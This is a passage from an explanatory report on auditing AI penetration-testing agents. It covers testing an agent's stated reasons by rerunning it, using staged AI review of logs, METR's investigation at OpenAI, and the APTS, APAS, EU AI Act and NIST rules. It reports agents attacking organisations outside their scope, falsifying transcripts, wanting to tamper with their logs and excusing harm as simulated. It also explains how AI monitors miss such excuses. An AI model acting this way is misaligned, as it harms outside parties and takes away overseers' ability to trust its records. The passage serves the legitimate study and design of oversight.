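Suppose the agent attacked D after reading a note that called it a test copy. It attacks D again in 40 of 50 reruns with the original note, and in 39 of 50 when the auditor changes only the note's date. The auditor then changes the note to say that D holds live customer records. If the agent still attacks in 38 of 50 reruns, the attack rate is only four percentage points lower than with the original note (95% confidence interval about −12 to 20). The mistaken belief then can't explain most of the attacks, and correcting the note won't make the agent safe. If the agent instead attacks in 3 of 50, its stated reason has good support, and the owner should correct the note and find out who wrote it.

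Sometimes the owner can't rerun the agent, for example because the provider has withdrawn that version of the model. The auditor should then quote the agent's stated reason as the agent's own statement and mark the claim that this reason caused the attack as undecidable, in Zhao's terms. The attack on D is a breach of scope whatever caused it.

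## Using AI to review agents' logs

Testing an agent's stated reason for an action means rerunning one transcript dozens of times, so the auditor must already know which transcript to test. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for its four incidents, and Claude did most of the reading because there were too many for people to read. AI reviewers also make mistakes, which are hard to notice when nobody has time to read the same material.

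### Searching in stages

A large search can use a lightweight program to scan every log, a language model to read the logs the program keeps, and people to read what the model flags. Suppose the owner of the example network has a year of test runs and wants to know whether an agent ever attacked D. The program keeps every run whose log contains D's address. The model separates runs in which the agent appears to have attacked D from those in which it only noticed that D existed, and a person checks the suspected attacks.

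The program should keep too much rather than too little, because nobody will look at what it discards. For example, if a log refers to D only as "the customer database", a search for D's address will miss that run, and neither the model nor the person will review it.

Anthropic began its first search in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. To get results quickly, it had AI agents search for transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found another set in which Claude had internet access, which the search had missed. This set contained the fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic could not have warned the outsiders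 affected until about seven months after the attack.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from sub-agents and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. As Anthropic reported in September, this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, though there may have been milder ones. The first scan could also have missed an agent that damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems without using the internet.

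One person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds would often be far too little, since the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Why rare cases are hard to find

Two measures describe how well a search works:

recall = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases

precision = real cases flagged ÷ everything flagged

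In this invented example, 10 out of a million runs contain a breach of scope. A model flags 90% of the breaches and 1% of the harmless runs at a loose threshold, and 60% of the breaches and 0.01% of the harmless runs at a strict one. In the last row, a second model rereads every run flagged at the loose threshold and keeps 95% of the breaches and 1% of the false alarms.

| Review | Breaches found, on average | False alarms | Precision | Human checking, at five minutes each |
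|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| Strict threshold | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 9 hours |
| Loose, then a second model | 8.6 | 100 | 7.9% | 9 hours |

The loose model is right about 99% of harmless runs, yet more than 99.9% of its alerts are false because harmless runs are so common. A person who has rejected 1,000 false alarms in a row may well reject the next real one. The strict threshold solves that problem but misses four breaches, each of which could leave an organisation unaware that it was attacked. Using two stages avoids most of the false alarms and most of the missed breaches. The results in the last row are probably better than they would be in practice, because the harmless runs that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like breaches.

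Anthropic was looking for much rarer events. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts in the second search. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed (another invented figure), people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

The recall of a staged search is the product of four shares:

overall recall = coverage × program's recall × model's recall × people's recall

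Coverage is the share of all real cases that are in the collection, and each later factor is the share of the remaining cases that its stage passes on. With coverage of 95% and recalls of 98%, 90% and 95%, the search finds about 80% of the cases. Coverage was the weak point in Anthropic's first search. The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so a better model reading the same runs would not have found it.

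The second search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that misses half of all cases would still find all four about one time in 16, and the people who designed this search already knew about those incidents. Similar caution applies to METR's (2026) announcement on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

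### The investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an AI-assisted audit concerns the Hugging Face intrusion. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

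Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (fragments of words). If they averaged three million, one person working full-time would need about a month to read each and about a century to read them all. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. This used roughly $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have cost about $2.8 billion, though many of those were probably much shorter. This much analysis is affordable only after a search has been narrowed down.

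The investigators' most useful check measured how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and looked among the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

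OpenAI had earlier chosen to go ahead with the smaller set because assembling a complete one would take substantial extra time. After the test, it used a simple search for agents that had used the main message store to select 1,196 transcripts, and supplied them to the investigators, who already had some of them. A new sample of 100 messages gave much better results. The investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, and failed to trace one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity. The fuller set also changed their findings, since they learned only on the third visit that some transcripts contained falsified passages.

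With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could be from about 86% to 97%. The sample also came from a single message store, so it excluded any agents that communicated only elsewhere. Scans of the transcripts suggested that such communication was a small minority.

The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. An auditor could rely on these estimates to put most events in order, but not to tell which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first.

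### Mistakes by the analysis agents

METR's report calls the analysis agents "often-unreliable". One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings.

Much of this analysis came from twelve sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, wrote an explanation for each relevant entry, and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the sweeps.

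The sweeps give some idea of the error rates. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a person about the attack flagged ten, but only three to six of them had actually done so, a precision of 30% to 60%. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified passages. A later sweep for those passages identified at least 96 affected transcripts but missed several that the investigators already knew about. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows the true total.

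Results also depended on the instructions. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. When a classifier could not reliably distinguish two categories of message, the investigators reported a combined figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of reviewer because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to private code and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other attacking agents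 had approved the change.

METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. Since nobody had that much time, this is a reason to check the agents' work closely rather than to stop using them.

### Testing an AI reviewer

An auditor can reduce the risk of shared bias by using a model from a different developer. Anthropic's second search also lacked this protection, because Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts. But the other model's safeguards may block the work, as they did for Hugging Face. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned the safeguards off. An open-weight model avoids this problem but may be less capable.

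A second model reviewing the logs helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of breaches independently, together they miss 1%. But if the same plausible excuses mislead both, they still miss 10%.

Comparing two reviewers can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose, in another invented example, that one finds 40 real breaches, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. If their mistakes are independent, the estimated total is:

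(40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two reviewers have found 50 cases between them, so they have probably missed about ten more. This estimate will be too low if both miss the same difficult cases, which two language models may well do.

People can check an AI reviewer by reading a random sample of transcripts before they see its verdicts. Seeing the verdicts first can bias them: analysts in Microsoft's trial caught far fewer dangerous emails after seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict. Blind reading works well for finding common faults, such as summaries that are too favorable to the agent, but poorly for finding rare breaches. Anthropic's first scan discarded about 472 million transcripts. If people read 3,000 of those at random and found no breaches, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 472,000 breaches.

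Planting test cases works better for rare breaches. The owner of the example network could mix 100 transcripts of staged attacks on D into the real ones without telling the reviewer which are staged. If the reviewer flags 90 of them, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The staged attacks need to be as hard to recognise as real ones. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning might do very well on transcripts in which agents openly admit what they are doing, so the agents in some staged transcripts should offer convincing excuses. The owner should also keep a separate list of the staged transcripts, or someone may later mistake them for evidence of a real attack.

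An AI reviewer should cite the log entries behind each finding. A program can then confirm that the entries exist and that any quotations match, which would catch some invented findings. A person still has to judge whether the reviewer interpreted the entries correctly. In the harmful code change case, the entries were real but the account of them was misleading. Citations also can't show what the reviewer left out, so people need to read some of the transcripts in which it found nothing.

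The auditor should also state what the search covered, since "we found no attacks" could describe a search of every run or of 30% of them. Like any audit claim, the statement should include the period and the records covered. It should also include the method for selecting transcripts, the share of known activity they contain, and the number of planted cases the reviewer found.

### Access for outside investigators

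METR could measure its coverage of the period it studied, but OpenAI had set that period. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the design of the security exercise had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Agents had communicated without permission during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

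The investigators could ask for data and interview staff, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't rerun it with altered evidence, the method that revealed most about Claude's stated reasons.

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period and the questions, could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some said no other industry would call such a report independent. They wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial control as transport accident investigators.

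METR's investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from API credits, and they say the report notes any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also say OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when asked.

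The coverage test shows that the investigators could expose a serious gap in what OpenAI had given them and get it filled. But OpenAI was free to refuse to fill it, and the arrangement offered no help with questions OpenAI had excluded from the start.

Before this investigation began, METR had set out what it thinks investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and permission to search training data for similar incidents. METR's September agreement with Anthropic about the four Claude incidents comes closer to meeting these needs. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

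In October, Anthropic went further and started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The investigation at OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the requirement of operational independence, since it relied on OpenAI for the data, the reviewing model and the capacity to run it.

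METR's later work for Anthropic was about the company's risk assessments, not a security incident, but it shows how much the terms of access can vary.

| Review | Evidence available | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Automated AI research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

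In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They agreed on its terms before Anthropic announced the wider access. For the November work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

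METR disagreed with Anthropic publicly despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see the disagreement, but they can't easily judge which organisation is right because they lack most of the evidence.

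In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity. She also worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make claims about risk that are specific enough to check. Claims about logs can be much more specific. People can use records to settle whether an agent attacked D last week, but they have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might one day resist human control.

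Auditors of security agents can also safely publish the number of transcripts searched, the share of messages traced and the results on planted cases, because these would help an attacker very little. They can't release working passwords or attack commands. METR published its sample size (100 messages) and the number of messages it could trace, which is enough for an outsider to recalculate the margin of error.

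## What standards and law require

METR had to negotiate for the evidence it saw at OpenAI. A company that buys penetration tests from an agent's vendor is in much the same position, unless a standard, a contract or a law entitles it to particular records. Two standards for such agents appeared in 2026, one covering whether an agent operates safely within its limits and the other how far anyone may rely on its results.

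### OWASP's standard for running a test

OWASP published the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS) in April 2026. It was still at an early stage in late November, when OWASP (2026) listed it as an incubator project at version 0.1.0. APTS has 173 requirements in eight domains: scope enforcement, safety controls, human oversight, graduated autonomy, auditability, resistance to manipulation, supply-chain trust and reporting.

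OWASP divides the requirements into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, enough to keep an agent in scope, stop it immediately and provide an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, including some that let outsiders verify findings. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous agents.

APTS also has four levels of autonomy, numbered differently from those of Shahriar and colleagues. The table applies the APTS levels to the example network, using the descriptions in *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, an unsigned critique of the standard.

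| Level | What the agent may do | In the example network |
|---|---|---|
| L1, assisted | One technique at a time, chosen by a person | A person orders e1, then e3 |
| L2, supervised | Several steps within one phase | The agent scans W alone but asks before using e1 |
| L3, semi-autonomous | A whole attack within limits approved beforehand | The agent uses e1 and e3 without asking, and stops short of D |
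| L4, autonomous | Campaigns that include targets it discovers | The agent looks for further machines to test, and people review summaries |

The critique's objection is that APTS requires a scope the agent can't change, although an L4 agent is supposed to add new targets. An owner can reconcile the two by authorising a range of addresses in advance and excluding D by name. The agent could then test any new machine it finds within the range, but it could never add D.

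OWASP (2026) lists 20 requirements on auditability and 19 on human oversight. Thirteen of the oversight requirements, including live monitoring and a human decision before any irreversible action, start at Tier 1. Three requirements show what the standard would mean for an L2 agent that has just taken W.

**Reasons and alternatives (AR-006, Tier 1).** The agent has to record why it proposes e3 and what else it considered. In a good entry, it would note that e2 was available but D is out of scope. An auditor would then know that the agent had noticed the route to D, although the agent may have written its reasons after choosing e3.

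**Timeouts (HO-003, Tier 1).** If the agent asks to use e3 at two in the morning and nobody answers, it must not treat silence as permission, so it leaves F alone. The log should record timeouts separately from refusals, because a long series of unanswered requests would mean nobody was supervising the test.

Starting at Tier 2, APTS requires the audit trail to be isolated so that the agent cannot reach it (AR-020). Tier 1 already requires hash chains but not isolation, so an agent may be able to rewrite its own log at that tier.

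HO-016, which covers alert fatigue, also starts at Tier 2 and is only a recommendation. This is a weak point because the standard relies heavily on approval gates.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's standard for using the results

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)*, released on 4 November 2026, has three reliance classes covering what a customer or auditor may use an agent's results for.

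| Class | What the results may do |
|---|---|
| R1 | Supplement a required penetration test |
| R2 | Add to a reviewer's evidence, for example by retesting a repair |
| R3 | Replace specified parts of a penetration test, if the reviewer's own rules allow it |

If the agent reports that e3 gives access to F, R2 and R3 normally require an independent evaluator to reproduce the attack from recorded steps. The steps must include a control test that should fail, or explain why none was possible. If repeating the attack would be unsafe, the evaluator can instead examine evidence preserved from the first attempt.

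To confirm a finding, somebody has to observe F itself. The agent's own description or reasoning isn't enough, and neither is agreement between several of its components, even if they use different models. This is stricter than asking a second language model to check the first.

An agent that finds only W and tests it has tested everything it knows about, so it could appear thorough despite discovering very little. For R3, APAS therefore requires a list of possible targets from another source, which would show F as untested. The owner's inventory isn't enough by itself because the owner may have forgotten a machine, so the evaluator has to direct or carry out a separate search.

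APAS also addresses the variation between runs that troubled customers of Noumi and colleagues' platform. For R2 and R3, the vendor must set beforehand how many runs to do and how to combine them, then disclose every outcome. A vendor that changes the underlying model must have the system re-evaluated before making the same claim.

When a person intervenes, the required execution record must separate the instruction they gave, its delivery, its enforcement and its observed effect. If the owner orders the agent to stop at 14:00:00 and the harness receives the order at 14:00:02, an auditor also needs the network log to determine when traffic from F ended. The evaluator must test every safety-critical stop channel from the person to the point of enforcement, so checking only that a dashboard button works isn't enough.

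Evaluators also have to compare runs where the agent knows it is being tested with runs where it doesn't, including whether it stays in scope and how often it invents findings, among other measures. A material difference limits the claim the vendor can make. This test is relevant to agents like Mythos 5, which excused harmful actions by saying its environment was simulated.

No certificates have been issued under APAS yet. The standard doesn't allow certification until its evaluator guide, profile registry and attestation schema are available. These documents will define most of the thresholds and test procedures, but the Cloud Security Alliance had not published any of them when it released the standard.

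The two standards overlap, but they differ most on who has to check the evidence.

| | APTS | APAS, for R2 and R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Hash chains from Tier 1, isolation from the agent from Tier 2 | Tamper-evident, and outside the agent's sole control |
| Decision records | Reasons, alternatives and confidence | Policy decisions, delegation, scope changes and human interventions |
| Evidence for a finding | Hashes and a link to the original tool output | Reproduction or validated first-capture evidence |
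| Independent checking | Optional | An evaluator independent of the vendor |

OWASP has no certification body and lets vendors assess themselves. One vendor, APVISO, advertises in *Autonomous Pentests With Proof* self-assessed conformance at whichever tier the customer chooses for each test, a claim that buyers should check.

The Cloud Security Alliance has also become more open to full autonomy. It earlier advised buyers that a penetration-testing system "must not be fully autonomous". APAS allows a test with no human participation in the analysis, but requires stronger monitoring and stop controls for it.

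### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to cover a delay like the one at Services Australia.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require hash chains. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a format that would record an agent's identity, actions and outcomes in a hash-chained log. The organisation hasn't endorsed the draft, so using the format wouldn't establish compliance.

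Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice faults, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This matters for a security agent because supervising it requires interpreting its requests.

Many security agents probably fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only tests a power company's network is therefore probably not high-risk on this ground, though one that also controls a safety shutdown might be. A system that monitors employees for insider threats could be high-risk under a different entry, which covers monitoring and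 evaluating workers' behaviour.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model's provider, not to the owner who uses an agent to test W and F. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They don't require the provider to give each customer a complete action log.

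The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 91, it can also request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

The Act's research exemption may limit these powers over security exercises like the ones in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real organisations. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies intended these exercises to be simulations, so it is unclear whether an accidental connection to the internet makes them real-world testing. The exemption is harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale. Other laws, including those on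 unauthorised access to computers, apply whether or not the exemption does.

### NIST's controls

US rules can be more precise about log entries. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, is mandatory for most federal information systems. Under control AU-3, an audit record must establish what happened, when and where, the event's source and outcome, and who or what was involved. Such a record would be enough to tell e2 from e4. Other controls cover reviewing audit records (AU-6) and protecting them from alteration (AU-9).

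These controls predate today's agents. In August 2025, NIST set out plans to adapt the catalogue to AI systems, with separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents. AU-3 alone wouldn't capture the document that led an agent to attack D, or show whether the person who approved e3 understood the request.

### What conformity proves

Most of the requirements on logs and approvals concern whether a record or an approval step exists, not what the person saw when deciding. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, illustrates the difference with the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Months later, the hospital may be able to prove that the clinician intervened but not what information was on the screen. For e3, an organisation should therefore keep the approval prompt, including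 the scope and the earlier actions it displayed.

The standard-setters can fairly reply that nobody can judge an approval without a record of it. They also advise buyers to look beyond a vendor's written policies. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* recommends asking for a real approval record, a log of a blocked out-of-scope action and proof that the stop control works, and it points buyers to acceptance tests for a deeper check. Astra, the security company whose employees lead the APTS project, argues in *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* that buyers should ask whether they can prove what an agent did, stop it instantly and contain the damage.

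However, a vendor can choose its best examples when a buyer asks for one sample of each. Even a large selection can leave out most of the evidence, as METR found at OpenAI. The buyer would do better to pick actions at random from an independent network log and ask for the approvals and evidence for each one.

Vendors have also written much of the material buyers will use to judge them. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* reports that every named contributor to the first version of APTS worked for Astra, which sells an autonomous testing platform. By November, OWASP listed 14 contributors. All four featured contributors to APAS work for Terra Security, another seller of AI penetration testing. APAS prohibits presenting a standard as neutral if a market participant wrote or controls it, and calls for a steward independent of any single vendor.

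Vendors know how these systems fail, so their involvement isn't a reason to dismiss the requirements. APAS contains demanding tests, some of which could count against products from the vendors that wrote it. The greater concern is that a vendor might leave out requirements, such as a minimum score for the people who use its approval screen.

The owner of the example network could run that test without waiting for a standard. The owner could plant ten requests for e4 among 200 approval requests, present them as routine database access, and block the attacks from running whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves six of the ten, the gate has failed on most of the planted requests, even if the log fully records all 200 decisions.
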